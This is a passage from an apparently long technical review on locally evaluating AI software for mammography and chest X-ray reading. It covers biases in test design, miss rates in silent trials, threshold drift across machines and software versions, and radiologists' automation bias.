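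A supervised pilot fills part of this gap. Clinicians see the results, and a human still approves each one. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting a pilot only after the software has met its success criteria, and only with a tested fallback. A pilot can show which results staff act on and how long cases take, but staff opinion is a poor measure of accuracy. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 78% of the 638 ratings clinicians gave in 13 weeks were positive. However, the ratings covered only 14.9% of the software's reports, and Kadoury and colleagues point out that clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases. A pilot also usually has no comparison group, so the software may not be the reason for any increase in cancers found. Because a human approves every result, the pilot can't show what would happen without that approval.

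A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether patients do better, or at least no worse, with the software. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare interval cancers, which a single hospital could not manage. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 trials, of which 70 had positive main results. But weak products may never reach a trial, and failed trials may go unpublished. Even a good trial tests particular software with particular machines and readers. Most hospitals will have to rely on published trials for evidence on patients' outcomes, and use local tests to check that their own conditions are similar enough for that evidence to apply.

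### How a test can give the wrong score

Many tests use the radiologists' original reports as the reference standard because the reports already exist. This makes the radiologists right by definition. Suppose 100 X-rays show disease. The radiologists report 80 of them, and the software flags 90, including 75 of the radiologists' 80. The software's true sensitivity is 90%, and the radiologists' is 80%. But a test that uses the reports as its standard would give the radiologists 100% and the software 94% (75 out of 80), and it would count the 15 cases that only the software found as false alarms.

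*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) tested software meant to pick out chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer so that radiologists could report those first. The software flagged 1,229 of 1,282 cancers (95.9%), but the study deliberately included only patients whose original report already described an abnormality, so the figure measures how often the software finds what a radiologist has found. That is defensible for a program that only reorders the queue, since a radiologist who overlooks a cancer will probably overlook it at the front of the queue too, but it would be the wrong figure for a program that replaces the radiologist. Some of the authors worked for the companies that supplied the software and its platform.

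The remedy is to judge the human reports by the same independent standard as the software. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes how Plesner's group did this in its second Danish study. Two thoracic radiologists labelled all 1,961 X-rays, and the researchers then classified the original reports in the same way.

A different distortion, verification bias, arises when people with a positive result are much more likely than others to have the test that could confirm they are ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have the disease. Counting only people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%,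 and a specificity of 35 out of 60, or 58%.

Suppose that the people who had biopsies were typical of their groups. About 67 of the 100 and 50 of the 400 would then have the disease, making sensitivity 57% and specificity 91%, almost the reverse of the first result. This correction depends heavily on the five cases found among people with normal images. With two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%.

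In mammography the bias can also make the software look less accurate than it is, as it may have done in Kelly and colleagues' test on old examinations. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* has the same weakness, because when the software flagged a woman whom the radiologists had not recalled, she had no further tests at the time.

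Longer follow-up reduces this problem but lowers the measured sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues' program had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at screening, and 54.1% with 39 months of follow-up. Follow-up also varies between studies, which makes products hard to compare. Of six studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two counted only cancers found at screening, one followed women for 12 months, and three followed them for 24 months.

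Test sets with extra disease cause a third problem. Reader studies need them because 120 ordinary screening examinations would contain only about one cancer. The ASCO Post's *Can AI assessment of screening mammograms offer similar accuracy to human readers* describes a comparison between software and 552 British readers on 120 examinations, in which 70 of the 240 breasts (29%) had cancer. The researchers found no significant difference between the software and the readers.

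The positive predictive value from a set enriched with cancers is useless for planning a clinic. The reader in the first section's example, whose value was 12.7% in ordinary screening, would reach 88% if 29% of cases were cancers. Because of the low-prevalence effect, an enriched set can also give a misleading measure of human performance, even if it measures the software's performance fairly. *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025) notes that evidence from ordinary screening mammograms, without added cancers, is still limited.

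### Thirty-one misses in 63,083 chest X-rays

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. A commercial program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, sorted 63,083 adult chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. The counts below are approximate, reconstructed from the published percentages.

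| | Radiologist's report abnormal | Radiologist's report normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: abnormal | about 28,900 | about 21,800 | 50,661 |
| Software: normal | about 750 | about 11,700 | 12,422 |

The software called about 750 X-rays normal that had been labelled abnormal, but some of these apparent misses were labelling errors. A language-processing program had assigned the labels from the radiologist's written reports, and the researchers excluded 412 cases that it had mislabelled. If all 412 were in this group, they accounted for more than half of the apparent misses. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly of subtle or overlapping lesions.

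Storey and colleagues estimate the rate of significant misses at 0.05% by dividing 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays. The software can miss a patient's disease only when it calls the X-ray normal, which it did 12,422 times. The rate of significant misses among those X-rays is about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. With so few misses, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 590 to 1 in 280.

If nobody reads the X-rays the software clears as normal, the risk to a patient whose X-ray goes unread is 1 in 400. A radiologist still reads the other 50,661, so including them in the rate makes the software look safer than it is. If the software had cleared only 1,242 X-rays and missed the same 31 findings, the rate over all X-rays would still be 0.05%, but one in 40 cleared patients would have had something important missed.

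The smaller figure helps estimate the total number of misses in a hospital with a similar mix of patients. Storey and colleagues also propose a more cautious use, in which radiologists would give the normal X-rays lower priority but still report them. The 31 patients would then face a delay whose length would depend on the backlog.

Neither figure includes findings that the software and the radiologist both missed, because the experts reviewed only cases where the two disagreed. Leaving X-rays unread would add little harm for those patients, since their disease is already going unreported. But the total risk of an important missed finding on a cleared X-ray is probably higher than 1 in 400.

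The trial also can't show what radiologists would do with the flagged X-rays, because they hadn't seen the flags when they reported on them. They had reported about 43% of these X-rays as normal. With so many false alarms, radiologists might stop taking the flags seriously, and only a test in which they see the flags could show whether that happens.

### A minimum local protocol

Before the first case runs, the hospital should write down the intended use, the software version, the threshold, the definition of "normal" and the pass marks, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a product after spending months installing it. Kelly and colleagues agreed on their margin of five percentage points before their study began. A limit on the number of recalls is easier to judge than a margin for specificity, though. A five-point drop in specificity means up to 500 more false alarms per 10,000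 healthy women, which would roughly double recalls in a service that recalls 5%.

The marks below are illustrative, for software that would leave normal chest X-rays unread.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Significant misses among cleared X-rays | Whole 95% confidence interval below 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of X-rays cleared | At least 15% |
| X-rays with no result | Under 5%, and a human reads every one |
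| Share flagged on each X-ray machine | Within five percentage points of the overall share, unless the patients differ |

The software in Storey and colleagues' trial would fail the first of these, although the figure of 0.05% of all X-rays appears to pass.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of diseased cases than on the number of examinations. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 diseased cases, and estimating one near 85% takes about 200. Kelly and colleagues recommend 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. They equate this with 10,000–15,000 examinations, but at eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take about 19,000–25,000.

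Few hospitals can wait for that many live cases. Bramley and colleagues instead measured sensitivity on stored X-rays of cancers, and used a two-month silent trial of 13,802 consecutive patients to measure the share of X-rays flagged. They compared three lists of findings that would move an X-ray up the queue. With the shortest list, the system caught 90.8% of the cancers and flagged 10.8% of the live X-rays, while with the longest it caught 97.3% and flagged 37.9%. A hospital can copy this method, but its stored X-rays should include cancers that the original reader missed. It should also follow up the live patients, since Bramley and colleagues only assumed that 1% of theirs had a visible cancer.

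The hospital needs a separate calculation for misses among cleared cases. If reviewers find no misses in a given number of cases, the highest plausible miss rate is about three divided by that number, so 3,000 cleared X-rays without a significant miss would meet the 1-in-1,000 mark. Software that clears a fifth of X-rays would have to process 15,000 to clear that many, and the hospital would need more if reviewers found even one miss.

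The hospital should also break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity, machine and anything else that changes the images. Small groups often include too few people with the disease to show whether the system passes or fails. Of the 115,973 women in Kelly and colleagues' stored cases, only 21 were of mixed ethnicity and had cancer. The hospital should record such a group as untested and look at each error in it. Differences in the share of examinations flagged show up much sooner, because every examination counts, with or without disease. About 1,000 examinations from one machine are enough to notice a rise from 5% to 10%.

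The count should include every examination meant for the software, even those that produced no result. In Montreal, 92 of 607 jobs failed because the examination contained no images of the type the program needed. De Vries and colleagues compared the human readers' results for the 4,992 Aberdeen women whose images never reached the software with their results for the rest, and found almost the same recall and cancer detection rates. A hospital can make the same comparison. It should also give the software some unreadable images on purpose, and calculate accuracy both without the failed cases and with them counted as flagged.

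At least two specialists should review the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software, using later scans and biopsies where available. They should also review a random sample of agreements, since the software and the clinicians may have made the same mistake. If the software marks a location, the reviewers need to check that too. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) scored both the breast and the marked spot, because a program can flag the right breast but mark the wrong spot. If the reviewers find a serious abnormality that the clinicians missed, they have to tell the clinicians, even in a silent trial. This doesn't spoil the comparison as long as the original report is already on file.

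The hospital will need good records for this testing. Kadoury and colleagues log every input, output, time, software version and clinician's response. They say two reporting guidelines now require this material: DECIDE-AI, for early clinical evaluations of decision-support software, and TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models.

If the software fails and the supplier corrects it, the repeat test needs new patients. Kwong and colleagues used their first silent trial to repair and retrain the kidney program, then ran a second trial on 711 other kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91–0.92. The same score on the first trial's images would have been much weaker evidence, because the team had already used them to make the repair.

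## Setting the threshold for local machines and patients

A local test needs a threshold before it starts. A threshold taken from a published trial can be wrong for another clinic, even if the software ranks the women there equally well. A different X-ray machine, or new settings on the same machine, can move every score up or down without changing the ranking.

The table shows made-up scores for eight women, two of whom have cancer. The threshold is 50.

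| Woman | Original machine | Machine that raises scores | Machine that lowers scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancer | 80 | 92 | 68 |
| B, healthy | 56 | 68 | 44 |
| C, cancer | 52 | 64 | 40 |
| D, healthy | 44 | 56 | 32 |
| E, healthy | 41 | 53 | 29 |
| F, healthy | 30 | 42 | 18 |
| G, healthy | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| H, healthy | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Flagged at 50 | 2 cancers, 1 false alarm | 2 cancers, 3 false alarms | 1 cancer, no false alarms |

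The AUROC is 0.92 on all three machines because it depends only on the order of the scores. Thresholds of 62 on the second machine and 38 on the third would restore the original result.

Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, found the same pattern in 17,777 real examinations. The AUROC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic ones. At a single threshold, though, the software flagged 13.6% of the healthy women on the Siemens machines and 10.3% on the Hologic ones, a difference too large to be chance. It found 90.1% of the cancers on the Siemens machines and 81.8% on the Hologic ones, but that gap could be chance because only 33 women on the Hologic machines had cancer. The paper concludes that the software's accuracy does not depend on the manufacturer. That is fair for how well the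 software ranks examinations, but it doesn't much help a clinic choose a threshold.

### A live test at 12 London sites

Kelly and colleagues met this problem in their silent trial, which ran from late 2023 to early 2024 and covered 9,266 women at two London screening services with 12 sites between them. They had chosen a separate threshold for each service using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the share of women the software would have recalled with the share the first human reader recalled, and then raised the thresholds.

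| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Two weeks is too soon to know which of the cleared women have cancer, so the researchers used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. They allowed the software's recall rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the first reader's. They also wanted the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number.

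One correction based on two weeks of data was not enough. Service 1 only just met the first limit, and only because the human reader's rate had risen in the meantime. At the earlier human rate of 3.8%, the limit would have been 5.8%. Service 2 exceeded the first limit by 3.3 percentage points, far more than chance would explain among 3,726 women.

The ranking had not deteriorated. Counting only cancers found through the screening itself, the per-breast AUROC was 0.98 on both the stored and the live cases. Kelly and colleagues blame several changes over the eight years, including newer X-ray machines and human readers who had become more specific, especially at service 2. Cancer was also more common in the second period than in the first.

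In the stored cases, the software's recall rate was 10.9% on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia. Only 4% of the women had been screened on the newer model, so the difference barely affected the overall rate of 6.5%. The live rates were close to 10.9%, which suggests that the machines account for much of the rise, although the trial did not separate the causes.

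If the software had replaced the second reader at service 2 and kept its original threshold, at least seven in every 100 women would have gone to arbitration because the software flagged them and the first reader cleared them. Kelly and colleagues count one arbitration as five ordinary readings, so these arbitrations would have used up at least 35 of the 100 readings that the software was supposed to save.

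### Three machines in one screening programme

A service with several makes of machine may need several thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. Among cancers found at screening, the median score was about 75 on the Siemens and GE machines and 28 on the Philips machine. A radiologist used to worrying about scores of 70 would see nothing unusual in the score of a typical cancer on the Philips machine.

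The researchers first chose one threshold for all three machines, which was 23, and then a separate one for each.

| Machine | Women flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

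Using a separate threshold for each machine reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. The program also flagged two more cancers overall, with four more on the Philips machine and two fewer on the Siemens. There were too few cancers for the researchers to choose the thresholds on one half of the data and test them on the other, so the same thresholds would probably do slightly worse with new women.

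Blum and colleagues also say that the program performed poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine, perhaps because it was trained on few Philips images. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because there were only 35 cancers. The program missed more of them partly because the Philips threshold was stricter, with a specificity of 92.0% compared with 87.6% and 83.1% on the other two machines. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on the Philips machine, 87.7% on the Siemens and 86.8% on the GE, and the uncertainty around each figure is larger than the gaps between them.

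The thresholds came from the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and so gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In the Swiss data, one point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity is 225 healthy women, so using the index means accepting about 170 false alarms to find one more cancer. This is why even the separate thresholds flagged 12.7% of women in a programme that recalls 3.1%.

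### The wrong women in the sample

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately set thresholds using the wrong groups of Swedish women to see how much this worsened the results. For each of three programs, they chose the threshold at which the program matched the radiologists' cancer detection rate in the group used.

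In Sweden, applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%, depending on the program. Applying a GE threshold to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%. Cancers therefore apparently scored higher on Philips machines than on GE ones, the reverse of the Swiss result with a different program. A service can't assume that a correction that worked for one program will work for another.

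The threshold also depended on the age of the women used to set it. When the researchers set it using women in their forties and applied it to women of all ages, false positives rose by 130% to 232%. When they set it using women aged 70 to 74, false positives fell by 11% to 26%, but so did cancer detection, by 2% to 9%. All three programs were less accurate in the younger women, so they probably needed a lower threshold to find as many cancers in that group as the radiologists did.

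An easier mistake to make is combining recent cancers with older examinations of healthy women, since it takes years to confirm that a woman was healthy. In the simulation, this raised false positives by 87% to 130%, mainly because the machines and their software had changed between the two periods. Using examinations of consecutive women from the same months avoids this problem.

### Settings and software versions

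Even two machines of the same model may produce different images. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British machines from the data stored with their test images. Each of the seven models had two to seven versions of the software that runs the machine, and three to ten versions or settings of image processing, which adjusts contrast and sharpness before anyone sees the picture. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. One screening centre had processing settings that no other centre used.

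The audit did not run any AI software on the images, so it can't show how many of these differences matter, but differences in sharpness can. Mackenzie and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by de Vries, in which an image-processing upgrade made the software recall about four times as many women. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images, though people could hardly see the difference. Resetting the threshold returned the recall rate to normal.

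Clinics routinely make such upgrades. Over 14 years, one medical physics department found between two and six software versions in use at any one time on its Hologic machines. Some versions lasted ten years and others only one or two. Manufacturers' notes on changes are not always complete, and a clinic can't always go back to the earlier version if the new one causes trouble.

The AI software also changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, and the newer 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. In MASAI, a score of 10 led to double reading.

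| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
| 3,071 false positives from human reading | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better on average, but it also ranks women in a different order, so no new threshold could reproduce the old version's decisions. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10, while 11 dropped below it. Among interval cancers, 23 rose and 24 dropped, leaving the total almost unchanged. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the update might find even more cancers than MASAI did, which is plausible. Still, a clinic that installs version 2.1 is no longer using the software that the trial tested, and all the Norwegian examinations came from one model of Siemens machine.

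Changes to the imaging equipment can also affect the ranking. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, used ultrasound to measure the stiffness of 385 patients' breast lumps with both the old and the new imaging software, then gave the results to several prediction models. One model's AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 after the update, while another's fell from 0.894 to 0.847. These were simple research models, not commercial products, but the second shows how an update can worsen the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

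### Correcting the scores automatically

If a machine has only shifted the scores, software can shift them back. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without knowing who has cancer. The method needs recent women's scores on the new machine and the scores of a reference group, usually the women whose scores the developer used to choose the threshold. It replaces each new score with the reference score at the same percentile. Suppose a woman scores 62 on the new machine, higher than 95% of the women there. If 95% of the reference group scored below 50, her corrected score is 50.

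The researchers tested this correction on three makes of machine that were not in their program's training data. On one, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 1.30 to 1.65. On the other two, the sum barely changed, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between the two measures. It also worked after a simulated upgrade that sharpened the images. Because it adjusts each machine separately, upgrading one doesn't affect the others. Unlike a separate threshold for each machine, the correction also keeps the meaning of a score of 50 roughly the same for radiologists.

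Roschewitz and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that develops such software, found that 250 examinations from the new machine were enough. But most of their tests used a threshold that flags nearly one healthy woman in five. They report that other thresholds work too, but one that flags 5% of women would depend mainly on the dozen highest of those 250 scores, so a screening service should collect more examinations.

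More seriously, the method assumes cancer is about as common in the new group as in the reference group. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of the reference group, and the service moves the machine to a clinic where 10% of women have cancer. After the correction, the software would still flag only 5% of women, so it would miss at least half of the cancers.

The correction can hide a fault for the same reason. If a broken image file made the scores random, the software would still flag 5% of women and its recall rate would look normal. A service that uses automatic correction should therefore keep and monitor the uncorrected scores. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so a person can look for other causes. They advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores have shifted.

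### A procedure for a local threshold

The steps below are written for mammography, but they would suit most tests in which software gives a score.

1. Decide how many extra false alarms the service will accept to find one more cancer, and how many flags its staff can review. Radiologists, managers and patients' representatives should settle this before anyone sees the local scores.

2. Collect scores from consecutive women on each machine in a silent trial. If the service can accept flags on 6% of women and has scores for 2,000 women from one machine, the threshold is the 120th highest score. The true rate will then probably be within about one percentage point of 6%. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the developer used 10,000 examinations from each screening centre to set the threshold, as it says it would before clinical use. That is more precise for the centre as a whole, but can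 still hide a difference between machines.

3. Check the flag rate on new women, and check the misses and the ranking on stored cancers from the same model of machine.

4. Adjust the threshold if the difference is larger than chance would explain. A machine that examines 250 women a week should produce about 15 flags at a rate of 6%, but anything from eight to 22 would be unremarkable. Someone who changed the threshold after every unusual week would mostly be reacting to noise. If no threshold gives an acceptable result on one machine, the service should switch the software off there and return those examinations to human readers.

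5. Record the threshold, the date, the reason and the examinations behind it, together with the versions of the AI software and the machine's software, the processing settings and the dose. Most of this is stored with each image, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers keep it in different places and often in codes with no published key. The service will probably need its medical physicists to extract it.

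6. Repeat the steps after any change to the machine, its settings or the AI software. Changes that nobody announces need alarms of their own. For a planned processing upgrade, the service can save a few hundred unprocessed images beforehand and process them both ways, so that any difference in scores must come from the upgrade and not from the women. Few clinics keep unprocessed images for long, so someone has to arrange this before the engineer arrives.

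## When readers follow a wrong machine

Even with a well-chosen threshold, software will miss some cancers and flag some healthy women. A human reading alongside it can correct both kinds of mistake, which is the usual reason for keeping a human reader. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's result more weight than it deserves, weakens this protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

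The bias leads readers to accept the software's false flags (errors of commission) and to miss things because the software did not flag them (errors of omission). Lindow and colleagues found 36 errors of commission in which Swedish doctors left a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter uncorrected. Omissions are harder to notice, since a false flag at least marks a place to look.

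### Wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from a sham AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

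| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

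These drops probably exaggerate the harm. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, and a right suggestion may have helped some radiologists reach the correct grade. A grade off by one step also counted as wrong, even if the error would not have affected the woman's care. The experiment still shows that very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, although five people are too few to tell how often they do.

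Older experiments with electrocardiograms provide some of the missing evidence. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), 30 doctors in specialist training interpreted 100 tracings in three phases: first with no computer diagnosis, then with a single one that was wrong half the time, and then with a choice of four. A correct single diagnosis raised their accuracy, and a wrong one reduced it substantially. This is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, because the same doctors had also read the tracings unaided.

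A wrong computer diagnosis can affect treatment even when it doesn't change how a doctor reads the ECG. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports an experiment in which 105 junior doctors each took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some included a false computer statement that the heart muscle was short of blood. The two groups interpreted the ECG in much the same way, but 30% of the doctors with the false statement recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Even among doctors who concluded that the heart was short of blood, the figures were 54% and 25%.

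Perhaps the printed statement made them more confident in a conclusion they had already reached. The experiment used only one tracing, so the effect may be larger or smaller with others. But a hospital that scores only its doctors' readings could miss this kind of harm.

Experience gives readers some protection against false flags. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some in which the software falsely flagged harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

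*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 tracings from ordinary practice. Doctors changed about 30% of the computer's reports. The rate was 24.7% for doctors with under 15 years of experience, 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% for those with over 36 years. These rates don't show whether the changes were right, but they are a reason not to assume that the most senior reader will be the most critical.

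### Cancers the software misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial program's own errors, because a sham program can't show how readers respond to the mistakes that real software makes. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 examinations without software. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the program's marks. An eye tracker recorded where they looked both times. The program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

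On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, so a typical reader went from finding about ten of them to finding five or six. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader went from clearing about three of the healthy women to clearing five or six.

Specificity probably rose despite the false flags because the program marked any area that scored 10 or more out of 100, and a reader might well take a low score as mild reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman whose images had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the software, and two did with it. A score of 35 counted as a false positive in the experiment, but when Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested a program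 from the same company, they counted an examination as flagged only if it scored 40 or more. So the result does not show that readers can safely ignore false flags in general, and the brain scans suggest that many can't.

Readers always had the software in the second round, and no comparison group read the examinations twice without it, so repetition could explain some of the change. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI. Over time, they might learn its weaknesses or come to trust it more.

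The larger experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. When their radiologists read all 758 examinations a second time, with software, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed the first time. False alarms fell from 124 to 53.

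The radiologists had moved about halfway towards the software's stricter threshold. They flagged 444 examinations without it and 352 with it, while the software alone flagged 276. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from a second kind of automation bias, in which readers copy the software's mistakes and make more errors of every sort. Only the first kind could ever be useful, for instance to make a group of readers more consistent.

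These tests contained a high proportion of cancers, and readers flag more when cancer is common. Even when the software lowered their sensitivity to 75%, these radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original screening readers had. Readers in an ordinary clinic already clear about 98% of healthy women, so they have little room to flag fewer. Sensitivity may therefore fall less there than in the experiments, and the large gain in specificity will almost certainly be smaller.

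### Why readers follow the software

Readers follow a wrong machine partly because following it is often reasonable. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and that the software flags 85% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women. Of the 8,940 women it leaves unflagged, 12 have cancer. That is 1 in 745, compared with 1 in 125 before the software ran. A sensible reader who knows this will want stronger evidence before recalling an unflagged woman. Following the software becomes a bias when the reader trusts it more than its record justifies, or hardly examines an image because it has no flag.

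Attention is the cause that researchers can measure most directly. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that their sensitivity and specificity did not change. When Taib and colleagues' readers viewed cancers that the software had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they found little more than half as many of these cancers with the software.

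Judgement probably matters at least as much. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, individual readings changed from positive to negative 168 times once the software was available, and in 57 of those the woman had cancer. Only six readings changed the other way. Of the 168 reversed readings, 161 had originally received the middle grade on a five-point scale. So the radiologists had noticed something in most of these images the first time, and the software's low score may have led them to think it was harmless. They also spent an average of 13 seconds per double-read examination instead of 21, so they may have overlooked some of the lesions the second time.

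Trust depends on what readers know about the program. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four French radiologists read examinations of 220 women that either another radiologist or a commercial program had already marked. They had read a summary of the program's accuracy and typical errors. They could see the earlier marks, but for half the cases they didn't know whether a human or the program had made them.

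These radiologists were more critical of the program than of their colleagues. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the program as when it came from a human. The advantage came mainly from cancelled false alarms, so the result does not necessarily contradict the other experiments, though it seems to. The program had raised many false alarms, which gave the radiologists good reason to doubt its marks.

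Second readers corrected missed cancers less often than false alarms. The published counts combine human and software first readings, and score each breast separately. When the first reader had raised a false alarm, the second cancelled it in 193 of 394 readings, or 49%. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second found it in 20 of 52, or 38%. Some of those cancers were probably hard to see, but a radiologist who is sceptical of a program's marks may not be sceptical when it leaves an image unmarked.

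Workload is the least tested of the usual explanations. These experiments did not compare busy readers with unhurried ones, though a tired or hurried reader plausibly relies more on the software.

### When a biased reader still does better with software

A reader can be biased and still find more cancers with the software than without it. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the software flags, *a* the share of flagged cancers that the reader then recalls, and *b* the share of unflagged cancers that the reader finds anyway. Then:

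aided sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

The omission form of automation bias lowers *b*. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, *b* was 0.39 with the software, compared with 0.71 for readers working alone. If we assume that *a* is 0.90 and that the software flags 85% of cancers, aided sensitivity is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.39, or 82%. If readers stayed as alert as they were without the software, keeping *b* at 0.71, it would be 87%.

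Of every 10,000 women screened, 80 have cancer. The software flags 68 of them and leaves 12 unflagged. Readers find about five of those 12 when they could have found eight or nine, so they miss about four cancers because of the bias. If unaided readers would find 71% of all 80 cancers, that is 57. Aided readers find about 66, nine more, despite the bias.

This gain disappears if the software misses too many cancers. With these values, aided reading is worse than unaided reading at 71% once *s* falls below about 0.63.

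However, 71% is the unaided sensitivity only for the 14 cancers that the software missed. Those 14 are probably harder to detect than average, so readers working alone would find more than 71% of all cancers, and the software would have to be better to make up for the bias. A fairer test is whether readers gain more detections among flagged cancers than they lose among unflagged ones. The last column below gives the improvement on flagged cancers needed to break even.

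| Cancers the software flags | Aided sensitivity with the bias | Aided sensitivity without the bias | Improvement needed on flagged cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 89% | 1.7 points |
| 85% | 82% | 87% | 5.6 points |
| 75% | 77% | 85% | 10.7 points |
| 65% | 72% | 83% | 17.2 points |

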